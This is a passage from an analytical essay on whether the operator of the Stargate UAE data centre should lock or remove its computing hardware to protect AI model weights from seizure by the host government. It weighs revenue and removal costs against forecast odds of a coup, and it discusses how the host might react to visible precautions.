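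The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would earn about $400 million a month, or $13 million a day, based on Carnegie's revenue figures. If locking the machines for a day protected weights worth $1 billion, it would be worth giving up that day's revenue whenever the chance of seizure was above 1.3 percent. The $1 billion is only an illustration, since nobody has published a price for such weights.

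Removal is far more expensive. The computing equipment in those two buildings would be worth about $4.8 billion, a fifth of the estimate for the full gigawatt. If removing, shipping and reinstalling it cost six months of revenue, or $2.4 billion, the operator would need to put the chance of seizure at 50% or more to justify the expense.

Forecasts usually don't give odds that high until shortly before the event. Burundi's 12 percent risk of a coup attempt was the highest of any country in 2017, and it covered a whole year. In 1990, Charles Allen put the chance of Iraqi military action at better than 60 percent, but only eight days before the invasion of Kuwait. An operator who waited for such odds would have time to evacuate staff and lock the machines but not to remove most of the cabinets.

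These calculations leave out the host's reaction. A Gulf government that saw an American company packing up its chips might take it as an insult or a sign that Washington expected trouble. It could block the chips from leaving, so the attempt to avoid a seizure would cause one. Other companies might leave as well, and a ruler's enemies could take their departure as evidence that he was about to lose power.

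Biden said afterward that the Afghan government had discouraged the United States from organizing a mass evacuation earlier in 2021 because it feared causing a crisis of confidence. The fear was reasonable, since so much depended on what soldiers expected, but the delay left far more people to get out through one airport at the end.

An operator can avoid some of this by making its precautions routine. If it locks the machines for an hour every few months as a drill, the host will have less reason to see the next lockout as a warning sign. Staff can rotate home on a regular schedule, and chips can arrive in small batches, so that delaying one looks like an ordinary supply problem. The operator can't disguise the removal of a thousand cabinets in the same way. It would do better to specify in the original contract when it may remove equipment, while the host still wants the campus enough to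 agree.
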